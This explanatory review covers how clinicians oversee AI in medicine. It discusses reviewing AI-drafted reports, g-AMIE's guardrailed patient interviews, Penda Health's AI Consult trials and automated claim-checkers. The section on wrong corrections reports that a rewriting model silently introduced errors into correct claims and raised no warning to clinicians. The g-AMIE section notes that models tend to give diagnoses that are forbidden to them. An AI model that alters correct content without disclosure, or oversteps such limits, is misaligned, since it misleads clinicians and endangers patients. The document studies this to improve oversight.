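No quotation can settle whether to halve the dose at once or repeat the test first. A chart of the man's creatinine over two years would help the physician judge whether his kidneys are getting worse, but two competent physicians could still disagree after seeing it. If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation will add little to advice like this. Their view may be too strict for medicine, because an explanation can remind a physician of something they had not considered, such as a previous bleed. The physician still has to weigh the options, so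 the reminder may improve the decision without saving time.

Another limit is that software can attach evidence only to claims in the draft, so a well-sourced page may draw attention away from what is missing.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested a screen for reviewing reports on how well patients with chronic diseases keep to their treatment. The screen puts charts beside the text. A small language model drafts the reports from medication lists, refills, readings from monitoring devices and a short dialogue with the patient. For each topic, the draft covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next, and it notes missing data instead of filling it in.

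The physician works down a single page, editing sentences in place beside the relevant charts. They tick a box to confirm the medications, choose a follow-up interval and approve the report. The software also labels each case "urgent", "attention" or "stable". A fixed rule labels a case "urgent" if the patient has missed an essential task, such as daily blood pressure checks for someone with hypertension, even if everything else looks fine.

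Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and raised one minor safety concern. They also rated each report from 1 to 10 on 12 aspects, with 5 representing the reports they normally write themselves, which typically take 15 minutes or more. The ratings averaged 4.86 overall and 4.79 for time and effort saved, so on average the physicians perceived no saving, even though they had changed little of the text.

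Zhang and colleagues describe an "accountability paradox" in which physicians have to verify the whole report, however accurate the AI draft is, because they remain responsible for it. If they are right, better models and better screens won't save much time until physicians have a safe way to leave some parts unchecked.

The pilot provides little support for such a broad conclusion. The paper says that review time remained comparable to manual practice, but it reports only the physicians' ratings, not measured times. One physician reported no change from manual practice, one rated the drafts worse for time and effort, and one rated them slightly better. The study didn't record which claims the physicians checked, so it can't show that they checked everything. They may have found the reviews slow because the page was new to them, or because 14 of the 24 cases were urgent and needed careful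 thought in any format.

Responsibility doesn't reliably make clinicians check everything, either. The Romanian users surveyed by Stoiacovici and colleagues worked on real patients' records but did not check every output line by line. A more cautious reading of the pilot is that some conscientious physicians save no time with a good draft because they read all of it, while others save time by skipping checks.

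The pilot also had no version of the page without charts, so the effect of the charts is unknown. Physicians rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, about the same as in their usual work. The ratings fit Fok and Weld's argument in one respect. The highest was for the description of the patient's adherence (5.25), which a physician can compare with the data, and the lowest was for the recommended interventions (4.42), which require judgment. But the gap is small, and the physicians were rating the text's quality, not how easy it was to check.

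### A physician signs off after the AI interviews the patient

Having the AI also interview the patient could save the clinician more work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. This version, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, may collect a patient's history but may not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A physician does that after reviewing the case.

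The process has four steps:

1. **Interview.** The patient and the AI exchange text messages. The AI first takes a general history, then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. At the end it summarizes what it has learned, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
2. **Guardrail.** Before each message reaches the patient, a second AI component checks it for individual medical advice. If it finds any, it rewrites the message, up to three times. This check is necessary because worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may provide one.
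3. **Note.** A third component writes a structured note. It begins with what the patient reported and any objective findings, followed by an assessment with possible diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. **Review.** The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. They can edit the note and the message, and then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

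The interview and the review don't have to happen at the same time, so the patient can talk to the AI at night and the physician can review the case in the morning. This avoids a bottleneck in some earlier systems. Vedadi and colleagues describe one such system, a chat service from the telehealth company Alan, in which a general practitioner had to rate every AI reply within 15 minutes.

The study used 60 invented scenarios played by actors. Each actor played the same scenario with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians judged the results.

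| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

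The comparison between AI and clinicians is less informative than it looks because the study changed how physicians work. They normally discuss a diagnosis with the patient as they go, but the study asked them not to, and they had to communicate by text without training. Vedadi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about how well these professions work in real clinics.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study with different physicians. Reviewers rejected the draft message in 4 of the 60 cases. If each of those patients needed a full consultation, the time saved would fall from 40% to about a third. Typing to a patient is slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary clinic visit could be even smaller.

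g-AMIE conducts the conversation with the patient as well as writing the note, so it can save more time than the chronic-disease reports. However, the reviewing physician has never met the patient and can check the note only against the transcript. In one case, the note omitted pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore listed an inflamed gallbladder as a less likely diagnosis. A physician who read only the note would have had no reason to question that.

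A reviewer who wants to know about a warning sign that the transcript doesn't cover has to contact the patient, which uses up some of the time saved. The study listed ten warning signs for each scenario, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them on average, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52%. A good clinician would not ask about all ten, so a score below 100% isn't necessarily a failure.

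#### Did the physicians' edits help?

The reviewing physicians often edited the notes, judging that about 40% of the sections across all three groups needed a clinically important change. For g-AMIE, however, the edits made the diagnoses slightly worse on average. They improved the quality of the diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43.

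One reason is that there was little to improve. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 91.7% of g-AMIE's cases, so a change was more likely to do harm than good. The clinicians' notes were worse to begin with and generally improved with editing. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this pattern could partly be regression toward the mean, the tendency for very good or very bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

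The reviewers also had other aims, such as shortening g-AMIE's long notes, which they sometimes did by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. They added urgent referrals and improved the advice on follow-up, but their changes tended to make the choice of tests worse. The reviewers consistently corrected invented details, according to the researchers' qualitative assessment. A score for diagnostic quality would miss most of these changes. If the main value of review is to catch a rare dangerous error, 60 scenarios are also too few to measure that value.

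Even so, the results give little support for sign-off as a safeguard. Schlicker and colleagues proposed that a person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, but these physicians working with the AI did no better on diagnosis. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the independent judges thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately. The judges may have been wrong in some of these cases, since physicians often disagree about what a message should contain. But if experienced physicians can't agree on which edits are improvements, a hospital can't assume that editing makes a message safer.

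The physicians might do better with practice and better software. They had no training in this kind of review, and in interviews they described it as hard work. Some wanted to contact the patient or arrange urgent care, which the software didn't allow. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because its notes were much longer. The study, which Google funded, ran g-AMIE on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now several generations old. A newer model might write better notes, but that would leave the reviewer even less to improve.

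### The clinician decides and the AI comments

The clinician and the AI can also swap roles, with the clinician examining the patient and making the decisions while the AI reads the record in the background and flags anything that looks wrong. In the apixaban case, the physician would prescribe 5 mg and the software would flag the creatinine of 1.6. The physician would have one claim to check instead of a whole answer.

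This arrangement also changes the consequences of AI errors. If the AI misses a problem, the patient generally gets the care they would have received without the AI. The AI can still cause harm if the clinician follows a wrong alert, or becomes careless because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. The clinician still does all the original work, so the arrangement can reduce errors but can save little time.

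Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built such a system with OpenAI's GPT-4o and named it AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and usually work without a physician present. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When the clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends everything written so far to the model. The model returns one of three colors:

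- **Green** means no concerns, and the clinician sees a check mark.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician has to read and acknowledge the alert, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

Penda found that the timing of the check mattered. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. The threshold for red alerts mattered as well, because clinicians start to ignore alerts if a tool raises too many. Early versions produced too many alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed the rule for histories but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

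WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the system helped a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, detect a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed the defect. Njeri did not need to trust the AI to benefit from the alert, because she could check the boy's heart in a moment. Fok and Weld favor this kind of easily verified advice.

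#### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analyzed nearly 40,000 visits, and independent physicians assessed the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

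These effects are large, but the physicians judged the notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

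The clinicians did not always act on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check on at least one part of the record was red, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software also ran invisibly for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Many of them read a warning and changed nothing, or entered their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy.

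Penda responded with coaching. It chose a respected clinician at each site to help colleagues, discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and showed clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate then fell substantially. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts, because the share of visits that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Each remaining alert still takes time to read and judge.

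Ignoring good advice can be as dangerous as following bad advice. Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice directly caused harm. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, an iAfrica article, reports that two patients died during the Penda study and that reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had followed the alerts.

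#### The 2026 trial: no clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial in 16 Penda clinics, designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

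The raw percentage of treatment failures was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The result probably reversed because the two groups drew unevenly from the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to get worse, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the effect of AI.

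The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it was not statistically significant. It is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. WEMU describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which could mislead readers into thinking that fewer patients in the AI group got worse. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the station that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because so few patients in primary care have a bad outcome.

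The notes improved again. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But on the specific decisions measured in the trial, the tool did not clearly improve the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real effect, but the results still strengthen the suspicion that the notes improved more than the care did.

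Clinicians' response to the red alerts may explain part of the result. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them.

| Panel's assessment of 1,000 red alerts | Share |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |

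The panel thought that clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The clinicians had formed their own view before they saw the alert, and most kept at least part of it even when the advice was sound, which is the opposite of automation bias. The physicians in the earlier experiments, who saw the AI's answer first or had to choose between two answers, often accepted bad advice. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but the order of work may affect which mistake is more common.

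The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so it shows the effect of simply turning the tool on. Penda already had a strong program of audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement. The trial also began four days after data collection for the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have used the tool before. Both the existing program and this earlier exposure would make the measured benefit smaller.

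AI Consult did not save time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and Agweyu and colleagues describe consultations with AI as slightly longer. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. The tool may therefore pay for itself in this setting, although this comparison excludes the cost of building and supporting it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the results may not apply in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high. A physician there may need fewer of the reminders that help a clinical officer working alone.

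### Short questions about what is missing

These designs give the reviewer little help with omissions in an AI-written note, but software can also look for likely gaps and ask the clinician about them. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*. It drafts a note from the recorded visit, asks the clinician a question of at most 20 words, and updates the draft with the answer. It can repeat this several times or stop if it has nothing useful to ask. In one example, the recording was unintelligible when the patient said how long the chest pain had lasted, and a single question recovered the duration.

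Hospitals already employ specialists who send physicians questions about their notes, mainly to keep billing accurate. Physicians find these questions a burden, partly because they come from someone who reads the note later. An automated question could arrive while the physician still remembers the visit.

The researchers compared AI-written drafts with the final notes from 3,000 real primary care visits and used a language model to assign a cause to each fact missing from the drafts. About a third of the missing facts were only in the patient's record, such as doses and past illnesses, and another third were examination findings that nobody had said aloud. A further 15% were in the transcript but left out of the draft. Better software could probably recover the facts in the record and the transcript without asking anyone. The researchers estimate that a short answer from the clinician could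 supply about 47% of the missing facts, mostly the unspoken findings.

They then tested the system with a simulated clinician, another language model that could see the correct final note and answered in at most five words. The table gives results for the real visits. Completeness is the percentage of facts in the final note that were also in the draft. The billing-code score combines how many of the correct codes the system found with how many of its codes were correct.

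| Maximum number of questions | Note completeness | Billing-code score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 44.3 |

Billing codes improved considerably, but the notes hardly changed. The drafts lacked about 53 of every 100 facts. If clinicians could supply 47% of those, questions should recover about 25, but five questions recovered only two. A short answer can add only a fact or two, and the software may not identify which unspoken findings to ask about. Completeness rose by about six points on practice transcripts in which the researchers had replaced explicit facts with vague references, so the system does better when the conversation at least alludes to what is missing.

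The study counted facts but didn't measure how much harm each omission could do. Recovering two facts could be worth the effort if one is a seizure, but not if both are routine normal findings. Questions about more serious gaps tended to help slightly more.

The study did not measure the time a real clinician would spend answering questions. If each question took 10 seconds, a physician who saw 20 patients a day and answered five questions per visit would spend almost 17 minutes a day on them. The first question would provide most of the improvement in the notes, and simple yes-or-no and recall questions captured nearly all of the benefit for notes. Billing codes needed harder questions with several options, so much of the extra effort would serve billing rather than the patient's care.

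These results are optimistic because the simulated clinician had the correct note and never got tired or refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 simulated the clinician, wrote the drafts, generated the questions and judged the results, so its judgments may have been biased toward its own output. All the authors worked for Amazon, which funded the study.

About 9% of the questions made the output worse. Many of these asked about something the draft already covered. The simulated clinician replied that there was nothing to add, but the software rewrote the text anyway and introduced an error. A physician who checked the draft before answering therefore can't assume that the rest of it is unchanged. Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving the draft alone when an answer adds nothing. When an answer does add something, the software could highlight every word it changed, so that the physician only has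 to recheck those words.

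## Software that checks claims and reasoning

Automated checkers compare the claims in an AI-generated text with the patient's record or the medical literature, and flag those they can't support. If a checker works well, the clinician looks up only the flagged claims, which could save far more time than a better review screen. But most checkers use language models too, so they miss some errors and flag some correct claims.

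### How an automated checker works

Most checkers follow four steps:

1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false.
2. For each claim, retrieve the passages in the record or literature that are most likely to bear on it.
3. Have a language model compare the claim with those passages and label it supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Flag the claims that lack support, or have a model rewrite them and check the new version.

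*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford checker that compares hospital summaries with the patient's record. In one example, an AI-written summary stated that a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct was intubated because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes recorded that staff had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards, so VeriFact labeled the claim "not supported". It labeled another claim, that he had arrived vomiting, "not addressed", because none of the retrieved notes mentioned it. It found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims.

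SourceCheckup (2025) applies the idea to citations by checking whether each source supports the statement that cites it. Such a checker can catch a real article cited for something it doesn't report, but it would accept an accurate quotation from an outdated drug label.

Some systems also correct the errors they find. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a model that rewrites each claim it has judged false, up to three times, and then revises the answer to include the new claims.

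### What goes wrong at each step

Splitting text into separate claims can create claims that nobody made. One AI-written summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and reported that they showed no sign of various conditions, including an infection around the eye. VeriFact extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which that test cannot do. Checking whole sentences avoids this problem, but a sentence that is only partly right still gets a single label. Physicians' own notes are also hard to divide, because they contain fragments, questions and instructions. When Chung and colleagues split physicians' summaries into sentences, about 20% of the pieces weren't checkable statements. The share fell to 0.4% when a language model rewrote the text as simple claims.

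Retrieval fails when the search misses existing evidence. VeriFact also breaks the patient's notes into short facts and retrieves those closest to each claim. With its best search method and five facts per claim, its labels matched clinicians' labels for about 74% of the sentences in AI-written summaries, counting "not supported" and "not addressed" as one label. With 50 facts per claim, the labels matched for about 93%.

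A search can also return outdated evidence. VeriFact did about equally well with or without dates on the retrieved facts, which suggests that the model judging them made little use of the dates. In the apixaban example, such a checker could find the old creatinine of 1.4 and label the claim supported. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, so it would pass an error copied from one note to the next.

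The judging model then has to determine whether a passage supports the claim. VeriFact often labeled claims "not supported" when clinicians had labeled them "not addressed". The difference matters to the reviewer because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unmentioned one may be something the clinician learned at the bedside.

Clinicians found these labels difficult too. Three clinicians labeled each claim. When at least one chose "not supported" for a claim from an AI-written summary, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees (33%), so the three clinicians were rarely unanimous, and the software often had no settled answer to match in these cases.

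### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the intensive care records of 100 patients at a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, one by a physician and one by Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. The 2025 preprint lists 13,290 statements from these summaries, some whole sentences and some single claims. The dataset for the final paper, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070. Twenty-five clinicians searched the records and labeled the statements, and a majority vote usually decided the correct label.

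The labeling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes each time a clinician checked a statement. At that rate, checking the 30 claims in the summary of the man with the infected bile duct would take more than an hour. The earlier model of one answer used 1.5 minutes per check, which may be too low for claims about a hospital stay.

These are the preprint's best results for AI-written summaries:

| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' final label | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
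|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

The preprint's abstract compares the 92.7% for sentences with the 88.5% for claims and suggests that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* and HLTH (2026) report a similar comparison from the final paper in *NEJM AI*, 93.2% against 88.5%. For single claims, however, the preprint shows almost no difference between VeriFact and clinicians.

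Even within a row of the table, the comparison is biased toward the software. VeriFact's score measures agreement with a majority vote, which removes much of the noise in individual judgments, while the clinicians' score measures agreement between individuals. The researchers also tried many settings and reported the best result on the same 100 patients. The safer conclusion is that VeriFact labels claims about as consistently as a clinician does.

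Agreement was lower for summaries written by physicians. It peaked at about 79% for single claims, even with the two negative labels merged, because physicians knew things that were missing from the available notes. The software may therefore flag a correct statement that a clinician adds to an AI draft from memory.

### Why omissions need a separate search

Chung and colleagues note that VeriFact can't detect omissions. It checks only the claims in the draft, so it would miss a seizure that the draft leaves out. Finding omissions requires listing the important facts in the record and searching the draft for each one.

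The hard part of checking a summary for omissions is deciding which missing facts matter. A summary is supposed to leave out most of the record, so a checker that flagged every missing fact would be useless.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians list the key facts that a discharge summary must contain for each hospital case. Several language models then vote on whether the summary includes each fact. The vote agreed closely with the majority view of seven physicians, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The models' agreement with the majority was statistically no worse than a single expert's.

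Checking a summary against a list of key facts works well for testing a summarizing tool on a fixed set of cases. It saves less effort in daily practice, because a clinician has to know the patient's record to list the key facts. A model could write the list instead, but it might leave out the same facts as the model that wrote the summary.

### How many flags are real

An automated checker saves work but also creates it, because someone has to check every claim it flags. Suppose it examines 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. Someone then has to check 65 claims, 49 of which are correct.

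| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags mark wrong claims, so about three in four are false alarms. This happens even though the checker rarely flags a correct claim, because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones.

The checker is still useful. At 1.5 minutes per claim, checking the 65 flagged claims takes just over an hour and a half, while checking all 1,000 would take 25 hours. Among the 935 unflagged claims, one in 234 is wrong, compared with one in 50 at the start. But clinicians won't correct every error they look up. If they correct 80% of the 16 flagged errors, as in the earlier model, about seven errors remain, including the four the checker missed.

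The example also shows why overall agreement is a poor measure of a checker. This one labels 94.7% of the 1,000 claims correctly, but software that never flagged anything would score 98% and catch no errors. Anyone choosing a checker needs to know the share of errors it catches and the share of correct claims it flags.

If the AI that writes the drafts improves, a larger share of the flags will be false. With two wrong claims in 1,000, the same checker produces about 52 flags, of which one or two are real. A clinician who has dismissed 30 false alarms in a row has good reason to doubt the next one. Reducing false flags can therefore matter as much as catching more errors. In the original example, a checker that flagged 1% of correct claims instead of 5% would produce 26 flags, 16 of them real.

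### What an audit of a real checker found

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined a checker's flags by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared every claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. Three runs of each of four retrieval methods produced 606 flags. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 judge the same claims using the same passages.

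| What the audit found | Flags from the checker | Also flagged by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 234 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 113 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 21 |
| The claim matched a different version of the guideline | 37 | 15 |
| Total | 606 | 383 |

Only 47% of the checker's flags were true hallucinations, so a hospital that counted every flag as an error would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as the checker had correctly identified.

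The audit covered only flagged claims, so a physician also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found five wrong. The sample deliberately overrepresented claims that the second model disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. On these figures, the checker caught very roughly 40% of the errors, half the rate in the worked example.

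The five errors the checker missed were small and easy to overlook. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another raised a recommendation to the strongest class. Wrong numbers were also the most common kind of error among the distinct hallucinations the checker caught (25 of 59). Masimov and colleagues think a simple program that compares numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five missed errors.

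#### Harm from wrong corrections

The system also rewrote flagged claims, up to three times, until the checker no longer flagged them. Grouping repeated flags of the same claim left 160 distinct cases. The rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 actual hallucinations, but it introduced errors into 15 of the 75 correct claims that the checker had flagged by mistake.

When a checking model wrongly flags a correct statement, the rewriting model receives an instruction to fix a problem that doesn't exist. It may change a correct number to a wrong one, or make the statement so vague that it conveys very little. Neither model then reports a problem, so the clinician sees an answer with no warning.

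Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, but they counted only errors in claims that the checker still flagged at the end. Those 32 answers contained 49 such errors, 17 of which the rewriting had introduced. The low end of the estimate for claims that the checker accepted is 95 errors, about twice the number they counted, so the true share of final answers with an error is probably well above 1.7%.

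Flagging a claim is safer than correcting it automatically because the clinician can still judge the original wording. If the software rewrites a claim, it should show both versions and the passage that prompted the change.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

One response to these mistakes is to have a second model check the flags. In the cardiology study, the second model confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, or 82%. It also confirmed 113 of the 235 mistaken flags, but would have removed the other 122.

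A hospital could show clinicians only the claims that both models flagged. In this study, that would have reduced the flags from 606 to 383 and raised the share of true hallucinations from 47% to 61%. It would also have hidden 50 true hallucinations from clinicians.

This is a useful gain, but it is much smaller than two independent checkers would provide. The second model also judged 300 claims that the first had accepted. It flagged 11 of them, and the physician found eight of those to be correct, so it wrongly flagged about 3% of these correct claims. If the two models made mistakes independently, the second would have repeated only about seven of the first model's 235 mistaken flags instead of 113. (Some of the 113 may be mistakes in the audit, since the physician confirmed the true hallucinations but not the labels for mistaken flags.)

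The same overlap appears in the errors the first model missed. Masimov and colleagues point out that the second model flagged three of the five errors the physician found, but the sample contained every claim the second model had disputed, which inflated that share. After adjustment, the second model flagged about a third of the errors the first model had missed, compared with 82% of those the first model had caught. The one-third estimate rests on five errors, so it is very uncertain.

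Applied to the worked example, these overlaps make a large difference:

| Rule | Result if the two checkers err independently | Result with overlap like that in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a claim if either checker objects | 0.8 of 20 errors missed | About 2.7 of 20 errors missed |
| Flag a claim only if both object | About 2 false flags | About 24 false flags |

The two models could make the same mistakes for several reasons. They read the same passages, so neither could find evidence that the search had missed. They followed the same instructions and came from the same company. The second model had also written the original answers, so a misconception that produced an error could lead it to accept the error later. Some claims are also hard for any reader to judge, such as a recommendation whose wording almost matches the guideline.

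Three runs of the same checker together caught 71% to 80% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, while any single run caught 36% to 41%. A hospital that checked one fixed draft three times could gain less, because each run seems to have started with a newly written answer and some hallucinations may not have been present in every run.

A second check is more likely to catch errors the first one missed if it works differently. It could search the record again for the newest results, compare numbers with ordinary code, or use a model from another developer.

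### Models that grade a whole document

Some tools use a model to grade a whole summary for qualities such as completeness and relevance, instead of checking each claim. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared such grades with those of radiologists. Six models each summarized the Russian-language records of 30 patients having abdominal scans, producing 180 summaries. Eighteen radiologists, working in groups of three, agreed on grades for each summary. Six medium-sized models that a hospital could run on its own computers then graded the same summaries.

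The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 to 1. The models' overall results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model and the grading scale. These results show less agreement than they seem to, because when the coefficient compares only two sets of grades, unrelated grades average about 0.5. The paper's significance results fit such a comparison, between one model's grades and the radiologists' agreed grades. Converted to an ordinary rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, the overall results range from about 0 to 0.3, and the best result for any single quality, relevance, is about 0.5.

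The models' grades also depended on the scale. One model gave the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7 for completeness, but only 4 out of 10. The model listed the same faults each time. A hospital that required at least 7 out of 10 would have rejected a summary that did well on the other three scales.

Other models have done better. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in health care, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3-mini graded summaries using a validated set of nine criteria. According to the review, the model's grades agreed strongly with clinicians' grades (an intraclass correlation of 0.82), and grading took 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. This study and the radiology study used different models, languages and criteria, so a hospital can't assume either result will apply to its own documents.

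A grade also gives the clinician little help with a particular draft. A low grade can indicate that a summary is poor, but the clinician still has to find the error, such as a wrong dose.

### Why a diagnosis is harder to check than a fact

A checker that examines claims one at a time can approve a diagnosis that nobody has established. Suppose a woman has shortness of breath, a swollen leg and a fast pulse, and an AI tool concludes that she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The checker can confirm all three findings in her record, but the diagnosis is only a suspicion if she hasn't had a scan and the tool hasn't considered pneumonia or heart failure.

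*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to check for such gaps in lung medicine. Each disease that a tool suggests comes with a set of steps the tool should complete. For a pulmonary embolism, it should look for imaging evidence, assess the patient's risk and consider other causes of breathlessness.

The researchers built a profile of each disease from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the disease's typical presentation, the findings for and against it, the conditions that resemble it, the tests that tell them apart, and what a physician must know before making the diagnosis.

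VeriDx extracts the proposed diseases, evidence and test plans from the AI's answer and matches each disease to its profile by name. It then labels every obligation satisfied, unresolved or violated. In the woman's case, the missing scan would be unresolved, because VeriDx doesn't count a test that hasn't been done as negative. If the AI's answer still presented the diagnosis as final, VeriDx could flag premature closure. It also checks for missing tests, similar diseases that haven't been ruled out, ignored contradictions, unsupported claims and unsafe treatment.

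Checking a diagnosis is closer to searching for omissions than to ordinary fact-checking. Someone can look up a laboratory value in the record, but a diagnosis depends partly on questions that nobody has asked and on how well other diseases explain the same findings.

Whether a gap is an error also depends on when it occurs. An open question is normal when the patient arrives but may be dangerous by the time they go home. Cao and Chen therefore use 188 real cases and present the information in three stages. They report that leading models do well when given all the information at once but struggle when it arrives in stages. Testing an AI tool only on completed case summaries could make its reasoning look more reliable than it would be in a clinic.

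The profiles can't replace a physician's judgment, and Cao and Chen describe the obligations as defaults that depend on the patient. A physician may reasonably skip a scan if its result wouldn't change the treatment, and a flag for the missing test would then be technically correct but useless.

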